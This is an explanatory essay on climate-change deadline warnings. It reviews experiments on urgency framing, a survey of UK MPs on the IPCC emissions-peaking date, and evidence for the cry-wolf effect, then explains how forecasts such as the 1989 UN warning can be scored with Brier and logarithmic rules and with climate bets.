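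The effect on clicks is small, about six extra readers for every thousand notifications, and more than 97% of people ignored the message in either form. London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change* reports a 25% higher engagement rate for the same experiment, although the conference paper's percentages imply about 32%. Both figures sound larger because they are relative increases.

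The donation result needs more caution. Participants chose which of two charities would receive $100 from the researchers if their name came up in a draw, not whether to give their own money. The countdown shifted choices from turtles to bears, but the study could not show whether it would raise total giving to wildlife. The sample was also small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 24 percentage points.

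All these messages gave an impact date but no action deadline, so the experiments show how to make a harm feel near but provide little evidence about the effect of telling people they have ten years to act. The drought message also dropped a qualification. The usual claim is that as many as 700 million people are *at risk* of displacement by 2030, but the notification said they *will* be displaced. A newspaper made a similar change in 2005, when it turned "as many as 50 million" environmental refugees into a flat forecast. If far fewer people have moved by 2030, critics will be able to cite another failed prediction.

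Another drawback of a countdown is that it is accurate only when it is written. The 1989 Associated Press story gave both a fixed date, "by the year 2000", and a ten-year window. A reader who finds an undated copy can tell that the date has passed, but may count the ten years from today. The Auto Channel took advantage of this in 2020 by reprinting parts of the story and revealing its age only afterwards.

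### Urgency and policies that cost people something

People give up very little when they click on something or express a general wish for government action. Fesenfeld and Rinscheid (2021), in *Emphasizing Urgency of Climate Change Is Insufficient to Increase Policy Support*, looked at policies that would change people's daily lives. They ran survey experiments with 9,911 eligible voters in Germany and the United States.

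Scimex's *The urgency of the climate crisis is not convincing us* reports that voters who saw climate change as urgent were more likely to support "low-cost" policies, such as long-term temperature and emissions targets. They were not more likely to support "high-cost" policies that visibly affected their own behaviour, such as those to reduce meat eating and the use of fossil-fuelled cars. Changing how a message described the timing of climate change raised neither policy support nor feelings of dread. Explaining the purpose of measures aimed at consumers did raise support for the "high-cost" ones.

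This conflicts less with Kohl and Stenhouse's experiment than it seems to. They asked whether the government should give climate change priority, which, like Fesenfeld and Rinscheid's low-cost policies, has no obvious cost to the respondent. Their deadline article also gave readers more to think about than a change in how a message describes time. The results still differ on whether talk of time can frighten people. Kohl and Stenhouse found a greater sense of threat, while Fesenfeld and Rinscheid found no more dread. One possible reason is that many voters were already convinced. About 80% of the Germans and 64% of the Americans agreed that climate change was already a serious problem, although they worried much less about its consequences for themselves.

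These effects are typical in size for climate messages. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested the ten most-cited messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Journals review the plan for a registered report before researchers collect any data, so weak results are as likely to be published as strong ones. Six of the ten messages changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations. If a single article seems to move opinion much more than this, part of the result is probably due to luck or an unusual outcome measure.

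A deadline is also a threat, and threats may not be the most persuasive messages. Dasandi, Graham and colleagues, in *Positive, global, and health or environment framing bolsters public support*, showed different messages to 7,500 adults in China, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Presenting climate action as an opportunity won more support for climate policies than presenting climate change as a threat.

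### When people think emissions had to peak

In these experiments, people answered questions about a message the researchers had just shown them. Outside an experiment, a deadline can influence only people who have noticed and remember it. In *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas*, Kenny and Geese (2025) asked whether British politicians and the public knew one of the most widely reported deadlines, the IPCC's 2022 finding that emissions had to peak before 2025 to keep warming to 1.5°C.

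The polling company Savanta asked 100 Members of Parliament (MPs) the question in September and October 2023. Ministers did not take part, because they are not allowed to express opinions that differ from government policy. Later that year the polling company Survation surveyed 2,002 people in Britain, 1,542 in Canada, 1,514 in Chile and 2,177 in Germany. Participants read that an IPCC report had given a time by which emissions must peak, and chose one of six years as their best guess.

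| Answer | MPs | Britain | Canada | Chile | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 14.9% | 14.2% | 11.3% | 13.9% | 9.9% |
| 2030 | 30.8% | 31.8% | 30.7% | 37.3% | 26.3% |
| 2035 | 23.3% | 19.8% | 22.5% | 16.2% | 26.2% |
| 2040 | 11.8% | 11.5% | 11.8% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| 2045 | 3.0% | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| 2050 | 16.3% | 19.5% | 19.8% | 13.4% | 14.8% |

Kenny and Geese scored 2025 as correct and concluded that knowledge was extremely low. Only 15% of MPs chose it, and random guessing among the six years would have produced about 17%, so the survey gives no evidence that any sizeable group of MPs knew the answer. With a sample of 100, the margin of error runs from about 8% to 22%. Labour MPs chose 2025 more often than Conservatives, by 27% to 9%, but those figures represent only eight or nine Labour MPs and about four Conservatives. A similar gap among the parties' voters, 20%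 to 8%, makes the difference more believable.

The right answer may not have been 2025. The IPCC's deadline was *before* 2025, and Kenny and Geese quote a lead author who told BBC News so. An MP who knew the finding well would have wanted to answer 2024 or earlier, but the earliest option was 2025.

Kenny and Geese also cite a later BBC story to show that the BBC called the result a "key finding". The full headline was "Climate change: key UN finding widely misinterpreted", and the misinterpretation was that emissions could safely keep rising until 2025, which is close to the answer the survey rewarded. The question also left out the finding's conditions, an even chance of success and little or no overshoot, so participants heard that emissions "must" peak by a single date.

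The scoring is defensible because 2025 was the available answer closest to the IPCC's finding. The objection does not change the main conclusion, that most people thought the world had more time than the IPCC did. However, the survey cannot distinguish people who understood the finding from those who shared the common misreading of it or guessed.

Nearly half of the MPs wrongly chose 2030 or 2050, both well-known years in climate policy. The goal for 2030 is to roughly halve emissions, and the goal for 2050 is to reach net zero, which Britain has written into law. Kenny and Geese suspect that the MPs who answered 2050 were thinking of the net-zero goal. Those who answered 2030 may have been remembering the "12 years" slogan. If so, they had heard the deadlines but lost track of which task belonged to which year.

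A better-informed parliament would not necessarily have acted faster. Lucas Geese said in a news release from the Tyndall Centre, the climate research centre where both researchers work, that the study could not show whether ignorance, scepticism or ideology prompted recent calls to do less about climate change.

### The cry-wolf hypothesis

Paul Fischbeck, co-author of the count of 79 apocalyptic predictions, compares failed climate forecasts to the false alarms of the boy who cried wolf. He fears that people who see one forecast after another fail will stop taking new ones seriously, even when the science behind them is sound.

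For this to happen, people must have heard the deadline and remembered it. When the date passes, they must conclude that a forecast has failed and blame scientists rather than a newspaper or a politician. Their trust must then fall, and that must make them less willing to act. The survey of MPs casts doubt on how many people remember the date, but politicians' and campaigners' use of the 1989 story suggests that others can remind them of it decades later, often inaccurately.

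The closest test of the later steps comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Wingen, Posten and Dohle (2025), in *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, ran three experiments in Germany, comparing groups that totaled 3,761 people. Each participant read ten real statements about the virus by well-known scientists and learned after each one whether it had proved right. Eight of the ten had been right in one group, and two in the other. Both groups read statements by the same scientists.

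People who were shown a record of mostly wrong statements trusted scientists less. Their average was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7, a medium to large effect by psychology's usual standards. But the groups barely differed in whether they intended to keep their distance, wash their hands, wear masks or be vaccinated. In one experiment, the group with lower trust was slightly more willing to wear masks and accept a vaccine. Among people whose trust the researchers had not tried to change, trust and these intentions were correlated (0.25 to 0.67), so something else probably influences both.

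For the pandemic, this is good evidence against the last step of the hypothesis, but climate policy differs in important ways. People had their own reasons to avoid an infection that was spreading around them, whereas someone who supports a carbon tax has to rely much more on what scientists expect. The pandemic statements also concerned things like waves of infection, symptoms and the danger of the virus, about which scientists can be wrong by being too reassuring, while critics of climate warnings complain only that they are too alarming. Finally, Wingen and colleagues measured a brief change in trust, not the effects of decades of disappointment.

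Surveys of trust give only indirect evidence. *Gaps in public trust between scientists and climate scientists* reports that people in many countries have moderately high trust in climate scientists, but trust them slightly less than scientists in general. The gap is larger on the political right. Missed deadlines might explain part of it, but so might political opposition to climate policy, and a survey at one point in time can't separate the two.

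A large US experiment is testing 20 ways to strengthen trust in climate scientists (*Preregistration*, 2026). One of them, in the study's *Questionnaire*, is an article explaining that even climate models from the 1970s predicted global warming correctly. The article draws on the same 17 projections that Hausfather and colleagues assessed. No results appear to be public yet. They should show whether news of accurate forecasts raises trust, but not whether news of missed deadlines lowers it.

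### False alarms in other kinds of warning

Alarm designers have long known about the cry-wolf problem. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that engineers usually set alarm thresholds very low because missing a real emergency is worse than raising a false alarm. Operators then hear many false alarms, trust the system less, and respond more slowly or less often. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to heed collision warnings, and others in which they made little difference.

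Storm warnings are a closer comparison, because the public has to decide whether to believe an official. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm records. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher. This is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis because it measures deaths rather than questionnaire answers, although the areas may have differed in other ways.

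*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), by Joseph Trainor and colleagues, reported that residents of US counties with more false alarms took shelter less often, but that the actual rate did not predict how many false alarms people believed they had experienced. False alarms seem to matter less for hurricanes. After Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in 1996, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter asked people on the coast of the Carolinas about their decisions to evacuate, and reported in *Crying Wolf* (1998) that earlier false alarms had little effect.

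Volcanic eruptions show why officials accept the risk of a false alarm. In 1976 the authorities evacuated tens of thousands of people from around La Soufrière, on Guadeloupe, but the major eruption they feared did not come. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* notes that people later judged the evacuation justified, whereas failures to warn before other eruptions brought lasting criticism. It also argues that people lose faith fastest when they hear an alert as a yes-or-no prediction, and suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk. A climate deadline often sounds like a yes-or-no prediction, even when the scientists behind it meant a probability.

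Rode and Fischbeck's advice to state the uncertainty has some experimental support. Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019) reports that Americans trusted climate predictions more when scientists were specific about the uncertainty, but less when scientists admitted that other, unknown factors could intervene. An honest account of a carbon budget has to include both kinds of uncertainty.

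Lessons from storm warnings apply only partly to climate deadlines. A family that shelters in a cellar knows within an hour whether a tornado came, and may do this several times in a few years. A climate deadline passes once a decade or so, nothing visible happens that day, and people disagree about whether the warning was wrong. They learn about the outcome mostly from others, who may be promoting a list of failed predictions or defending the forecasting record.

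No study appears to have followed the same people from before a climate deadline until after it passed. Researchers could still do this for the 2030 deadline by asking a group of people now what they think it means, who set it and how much they trust climate scientists, then asking them again in 2031.

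## How a warning with a deadline can be scored

People still argue about whether the 1989 warning failed, partly because neither Noel Brown nor the reporter worded it so that anyone could check it. Forecasting researchers have worked out how to word a forecast so that it can be checked, and how to score it once its deadline has passed.

### What a scoreable forecast needs

To be scored, a forecast needs a defined event, a date, a probability, and an agreed way to settle disputes about what happened. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has scored experts' forecasts since the 1980s. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses the clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the whole future could answer it without asking what it means. Tetlock's team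 wanted to know which countries would get nuclear weapons, but that wording was ambiguous because India had exploded a device in 1974 without declaring itself a nuclear power. They therefore asked whether a country would officially declare that it had the weapons, backed by a verifiable test explosion.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes one forecast that can be scored and one that can't. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000. The measured figure was about 370, so the forecaster was close on the level but overestimated the growth by about a quarter. A 1964 forecast predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can score it, because its author did not specify how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable.

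The two best-known phrases in the Associated Press story are closer to the 1964 example.

| | "could be wiped off the face of the Earth" | "beyond human control" |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Unclear whether all the land must flood or all the people must leave | None, since the story doesn't specify what people would no longer be able to control |
| Date | 2000 for the condition, none for the harm | About 1999 |
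| Probability | "Could" covers anything above zero | None |
| Way to settle disputes | Maps and censuses would do, once someone defined the event | No measurement would do |

The word "could" is the hardest part of the warning to make precise enough to score. Open Philanthropy notes that forecasters use words such as "possibly" and "likely" for widely different degrees of confidence. If one reader takes "could" to mean a 2% chance and another takes it to mean 60%, the wording can't settle their disagreement. AP's headline writer removed the doubt by writing that the UN "predicts" disaster.

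Even a forecast of a physical event needs careful wording. In 1999 the sea covered two uninhabited islets at Tarawa, in Kiribati. According to Cultural Survival, an organisation that campaigns for indigenous peoples, the director of Australia's National Tidal Facility blamed overuse of the fresh water beneath the islets, not global warming. The event would have fulfilled a forecast that "islands will disappear", but people would have disputed whether it fulfilled a forecast that "global warming will make islands disappear". The word "nation" also needs care. In June 1989 the Maldives was the only UN member made up entirely of atolls, because the Marshall Islands, Kiribati and Tuvalu joined later.

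### The Brier score

The commonest way to mark a probability is a formula that the American meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Suppose that in 1989 two people estimated the chance that a UN member state would lose all its habitable land by 2000. One said 90% and the other said 5%.

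| Stated probability | Score if a state loses its land | Score if none does |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.90 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| 5% | (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 | (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 |

No state lost its land, so the right-hand column applies and the person who gave 5% did far better. One result can't show that 5% was the correct figure, since a forecast of 1% would have scored slightly better still. But it is a reason to trust the person who gave 5% more than the one who gave 90%. The first had put a 95% chance on what happened and the second only 10%, a ratio of 9.5 to 1 in favour of the lower figure.

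The formula also makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but announces *f*, the score to expect is:

expected score = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first part depends on what the forecaster announces, and it is smallest when *f* equals *p*. Someone who believes the probability is 5% can expect a score of 0.0475 by announcing 5% and 0.77 by announcing 90%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Tetlock and colleagues write that a proper rule discourages forecasters from shading their numbers "to avoid the more distasteful mistake". For a UN official, that mistake is usually failing to predict a disaster.

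The Brier score is poorly suited to rare catastrophes, because a person who gives zero probability to an event that then happens loses only one point. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is −ln(the probability given to what happened), so giving 5% to an event that occurs loses 3.0 points, and giving it zero brings an infinite penalty. Tetlock and colleagues recommend this rule when the danger is extreme, and their data show why. In 1997, specialists on nuclear weapons put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11% on average, while other forecasters said 18%. The specialists scored better because no war came, but they would have scored worse under either rule if one had.

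### Conditional forecasts and warnings that people heed

A forecast of the form "if A happens, B will follow" can be scored like a bet that is called off if A doesn't happen. The Brier formula applies to B if A happens; otherwise the forecast gets no score.

Splitting a forecast this way shows which parts each forecaster got right. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both put the chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea within ten years at 18%. One gives the regime a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of building the bomb if it survives, while the other gives 90% and 20%. The regime survived and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

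| Forecast | 20% on survival, then 90% on the bomb | 90% on survival, then 20% on the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea survives | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| If it survives, it gets the bomb | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Both together (18%) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A climate warning predicts both what governments will do and how the climate will respond. A forecaster can be badly wrong about one and right about the other. James Hansen's group is a partial example, because it overestimated future emissions in 1988.

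A warning that works is awkward to score, because a critic who ignores its condition will count a success as a mistake. The best example is the 1974 warning by the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy ozone. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, at first only halved production of the main CFCs, but later amendments ended it almost completely.

Paul Newman of NASA and several colleagues calculated in 2009 that, without the Montreal Protocol, the world would have lost about two-thirds of its ozone by 2065 if production of ozone-depleting chemicals had kept growing by 3% a year. If someone in 1987 had given that loss a 90% chance, the forecast's score would depend on how it was worded.

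| Wording | Result | Score at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| "The world will lose two-thirds of its ozone by 2065" | Almost certainly false | 0.81 |
| "If CFC production keeps growing by 3% a year, the world will lose two-thirds of its ozone by 2065" | The condition failed | None |
| "If governments phase out CFCs, chlorine in the upper atmosphere will peak and then fall by 2010" | True | 0.01 |

The last row matters most for the defence that a warning did not come true because people acted on it. Anyone can say this about a failed warning, but the claim is untested without evidence like that supporting the chemists' warning. Governments cut the gases, chlorine then fell, and ozone stopped declining, as the theory implied. Scientists also had direct evidence of the chemistry from the Antarctic ozone hole.

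This defence does not work for the 1989 warning, because the warming trend did not reverse by 2000, which was the warning's condition. The warning therefore failed if Brown predicted the loss of nations by 2000. If he gave no date for the loss, the forecast is still open, and climate policies adopted since 2000 may yet affect the outcome.

The claim about human control would be supported if governments tried hard to stop some named harm after 2000 and failed. Until they try, nobody can score the claim as right or wrong.

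### When a small chance is reason enough to act

A warning can be worth heeding even if the harm will probably never happen. The usual rule is to act when:

probability of the harm × loss if it happens > cost of preventing it

Suppose a government can spend $2 billion now to prevent a loss of $100 billion. The spending is worthwhile if the probability of that loss is above 2%. At 5%, the expected loss is $5 billion, so the government should spend the money even though there's a 95% chance that nothing would have happened. People reason the same way when they insure a house that probably won't burn down.

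The answer can change if prevention only partly works. If the $2 billion removes a third of the danger, it saves an expected $1.7 billion, so on these figures it isn't worth spending. The answer can also change because economists usually count a distant loss for less than a present one. At 3% a year, a loss of $100 billion in fifty years is equivalent to about $23 billion today. Five per cent of that is $1.1 billion, which again is too little to justify the spending. People who put great weight on future generations reject so high a rate, and many would say that the loss of a country has no price. Both objections favour acting on smaller probabilities, and much of the disagreement about climate policy is about these objections rather than forecasts.

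None of this justifies announcing a 5% chance as if it were 90%. The size of the loss is already in the formula, so an official who raises the probability because the loss would be terrible counts the loss twice, and the people listening then make bad choices. In the first version of the example, if another way of preventing the same $100 billion loss costs $20 billion, it isn't worth buying at 5%. At a claimed 90%, the expected loss looks like $90 billion, and the government spends $20 billion to avoid an expected loss of $5 billion. The exaggeration isn't needed for the $2 billion measure, which 5% already justified, and it changes the decision only when the spending isn't justified at the honest probability.

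Brown's word "could" was reasonable for a danger of this kind, and what rising seas would mean for the Maldives gave him good reason to call for action on a modest probability. Stating that probability would have strengthened his case, because a government can weigh a 5% risk against the cost of reducing it, but can't easily do so when told only that something "could" happen.

### The forecaster's dilemma

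Judging forecasters only after a disaster discourages honest forecasts. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the example of the earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's supreme court cleared the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

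Lerch and colleagues showed the effect of this habit with a simulation of 10,000 events. They gave one forecaster all the information anyone could have had, and a second only the long-run average. The third, the "extremist", had the same information as the first but added a large fixed amount to every forecast. The table gives the average size of their errors.

| Forecaster | All events | Most extreme 5% only |
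|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Across all events, the extremist's errors are about four times as large as the best possible forecaster's. On the most extreme events alone, the extremist scores better, because those events usually involve some bad luck that even the best possible forecaster could not have foreseen.

Forecasters who understand this have a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same incentive in ordinary businesses, such as a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. If managers check the sales forecast only on such days, a forecaster who always predicts high demand will look better than an honest one, and nobody will examine the days when the strawberries rotted.

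Choosing which forecasts to check by what the forecasters said, not by what happened afterwards, avoids this problem and the bias of lists that collect only failed predictions. For example, someone could gather every warning that gave at least an 80% chance of a named harm, then count how many came true. Lerch and colleagues show that sorting by forecast in this way does not put a good forecaster at a disadvantage. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck followed this principle in their search for apocalyptic predictions, since they chose predictions by subject.

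### How well people forecast 10 to 30 years ahead

Few researchers have tested forecasts over periods as long as those in climate warnings. Tetlock's best-known work ran for almost twenty years and was published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He typically gave experts three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position, and asked them to rate the likelihood of each. Experts on a country did little better than educated people from other fields, and accuracy fell as the forecasts looked further ahead. Tetlock had hardly any forecasts longer than five years to check at the time, though many readers concluded that expert forecasts are worthless beyond that point.

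Tetlock could check some of the forecasts in 2022. In 1988 and 1997 he had asked a total of 47 forecasters how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. He and his colleagues compared the answers with a simple rule that nothing would change. The figures are average Brier scores, so lower is better.

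| Question | Years ahead | "No change" | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Accuracy declined with time, but after 25 years the forecasts were still better than a prediction of "no change". Specialists on nuclear weapons had an advantage, giving an average 25-year chance of 72% to the countries that went on to test a weapon and 9% to those that did not. Specialists on borders had no advantage.

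The study gives some hope that long-range forecasting works, but doesn't prove it. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so a few correct judgements explain much of the result. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and Tetlock had chosen questions about things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Global temperature and sea level also change slowly, so there is reason to expect long-range forecasts of them to do well. Questions about how people will respond to a rising sea are probably more like the border questions.

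*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) cites a review in which 38–39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did. The paper's own check of forecasts that military writers made in the 1990s about 2020 found fairly high accuracy, especially for information technology. The difference may be due as much to the questions as to the forecasters. Open Philanthropy found that most old collections of forecasts lack probabilities and any simple benchmark, so a high success rate could reflect either skill or easy questions. For example, a 1989 forecast that the world would have more than 5 billion people in 2000 would have been correct but uninformative, because the population had already passed 5 billion.

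### James Annan's bet

Some climate researchers have made their claims scoreable by betting on them. In 1989, the year of Brown's interview, Hansen bet the atmospheric scientist Hugh Ellsaesser $100 that the world would set a temperature record within three years. Gavin Schmidt reports in *Don't climate bet against the house* (2021) that the world set one in 1990 and that Ellsaesser paid in January 1991.

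The best-known climate bet began in 2005. James Annan, a British climate scientist working in Japan, had heard sceptics say that the world would soon cool, and offered to bet against them. Waldman reports in *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost* (2018) that seven prominent sceptics refused. Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, solar physicists in Irkutsk who thought that a quieter sun would cool the planet, accepted a $10,000 bet. According to Mail & Guardian's *Betting on the planet's future* (2005), the two sides would settle the bet by comparing the average global surface temperature of 1998–2003 with that of 2012–2017, using records from a US climate centre.

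Annan had accepted a handicap, because 1998 was exceptionally warm, but he still won. *Climate bets* (2018) gives the averages as 0.30°C above the 1971–2000 level for the first period and 0.55°C above it for the second. The Russians never paid. Schmidt concludes that bets can't separate sincere claims from bluster if the losers don't mind a reputation for not paying. Having a neutral person hold both stakes from the start would solve that.

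The odds someone demands also imply a probability. A person who risks *a* to win *b* breaks even if the chance of winning is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). Annan and the Russians bet at even odds, so each side implied that its chance of winning was above 50%. Richard Lindzen, an MIT physicist who had spoken of likely cooling, would accept only 50-to-1 odds, according to Waldman, winning $10,000 if the world cooled and losing $200 if it warmed. The bet was worthwhile for him if the chance of cooling was above about 2%, a belief that is compatible with mainstream climate science.

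Annan has also lost a bet, and it can be scored exactly. The BBC radio programme *More or Less* arranged a £100 wager between him and the science writer David Whitehouse on whether a British temperature record would show a new warmest year by 2011. Annan calculated the chance at 87.5%, according to the website Skeptical Science. According to a reader's comment under Schmidt's article, 1998 was 0.55°C above the record's baseline and 2010 was only 0.48°C above it, so Annan lost. His Brier score was (0.875 − 0)², or 0.77. That is a bad score, but a careful forecaster who says 87.5% should be wrong one time in eight. Annan would have won if the bet had used NASA's record, in which 2010 was warmer than 1998.

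The choice of scoring rule can also decide who wins a bet. In 2007 J. Scott Armstrong, a critic of the IPCC's forecasting methods, challenged Al Gore to bet on whether temperatures would show "no change" or rise by 0.3°C per decade, scored by counting which forecast was closer each month. Gore declined. Schmidt objects that the IPCC's forecasts were nearer 0.2°C, and that monthly satellite readings are so noisy that early months can dominate the total for years. By 2020 the satellite record showed warming of more than 0.3°C per decade since the start of the proposed bet, yet Armstrong's running count still had "no change" ahead.

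Myron Ebell, who later compiled a list of failed predictions for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, refused a £5,000 climate bet in 2005 because he had four children to put through university. That is a respectable reason, and refusing a bet is only weak evidence of doubt. But people can give a probability without risking money, and few on either side of the argument do.

Annan told the reporter that such bets could be useful to Pacific islanders, who could bet on rapid sea level rise. If the sea rose slowly, they would lose the bet but stay in their homes. If it rose fast, they could use their winnings to build defences or move.

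### The 1989 warning as four forecasts

Brown could have stated his concerns as forecasts that people could later check. The four forecasts below rely only on what he or others had said by mid-1989, which excludes the IPCC's first report. The probabilities are reconstructions, and anyone choosing them now knows some of the outcomes, so the reasoning behind each one matters more than its exact value.

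| Forecast | Who or what settles it | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By the end of 2000, a state that belonged to the UN in June 1989 will have lost all its habitable land to the sea | Official land surveys and censuses | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| 2. The world will emit more fossil carbon dioxide in 2000 than in 1989 | Published emissions records | 80% | Yes, 15% more | 0.04 |
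| 3. The average temperature of 2017–2021 will be at least 1°C above that of 1987–1991 | NASA's global record | 90% | No, about 0.56°C | 0.81 |
| 4. If forecast 2 comes true, a state that belonged to the UN in June 1989 will have lost all its habitable land to the sea by 2100 | As for forecast 1 | 10% | Open | 0.01 or 0.81 |

Forecast 1 should have a very low probability because the best guess in 1988 was that seas would rise 12–18 centimetres by 2030, which implies only a few centimetres by 2000. When the UNEP official Stjepan Keckes spoke of "loss of nations" to the Los Angeles Times that summer, the article quoting him also described the expected rise as slow.

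Forecast 2 is a measurable version of the ten-year window. Emissions had grown over every eleven-year period since the Second World War, which suggests a chance above 90% that they would grow again. The treaty UNEP hoped to have by 1992 is a reason to go lower. A more hopeful forecaster who gave 60% would have scored 0.16.

Forecast 3 comes from Brown's own range of 1 to 7°F of warming in thirty years. If he was 90% sure of that range and thought the middle most likely, he gave about a 90% chance to a rise of at least 1.8°F (1°C). That forecast failed badly. With a threshold of 0.5°C, just below the bottom of his range, the same belief would have produced a successful forecast, so a forecaster with a wide range should give the chances of several amounts of warming.

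Better information was available from Hansen's middle scenario of 1988, which implied a rise of roughly 0.86°C over those thirty years. Someone who relied on it might have given a 1°C rise a 35% chance and scored 0.12. If the 1°C forecast is based on Brown's range, the three settled forecasts average 0.28, a little worse than answering 50% to everything. Using Hansen's scenario instead lowers the average to 0.05.

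Forecast 4 is closest to what Brown probably meant. Its 10% is the least certain number in the table, because it depends on ice sheets that nobody could model in 1989 and on what the people of the Maldives would do. The forecast's condition has been met, so it remains open until 2100. Before then, somebody will have to decide whether land the Maldives builds from dredged sand counts as habitable, which a careful forecaster would have specified in 1989.
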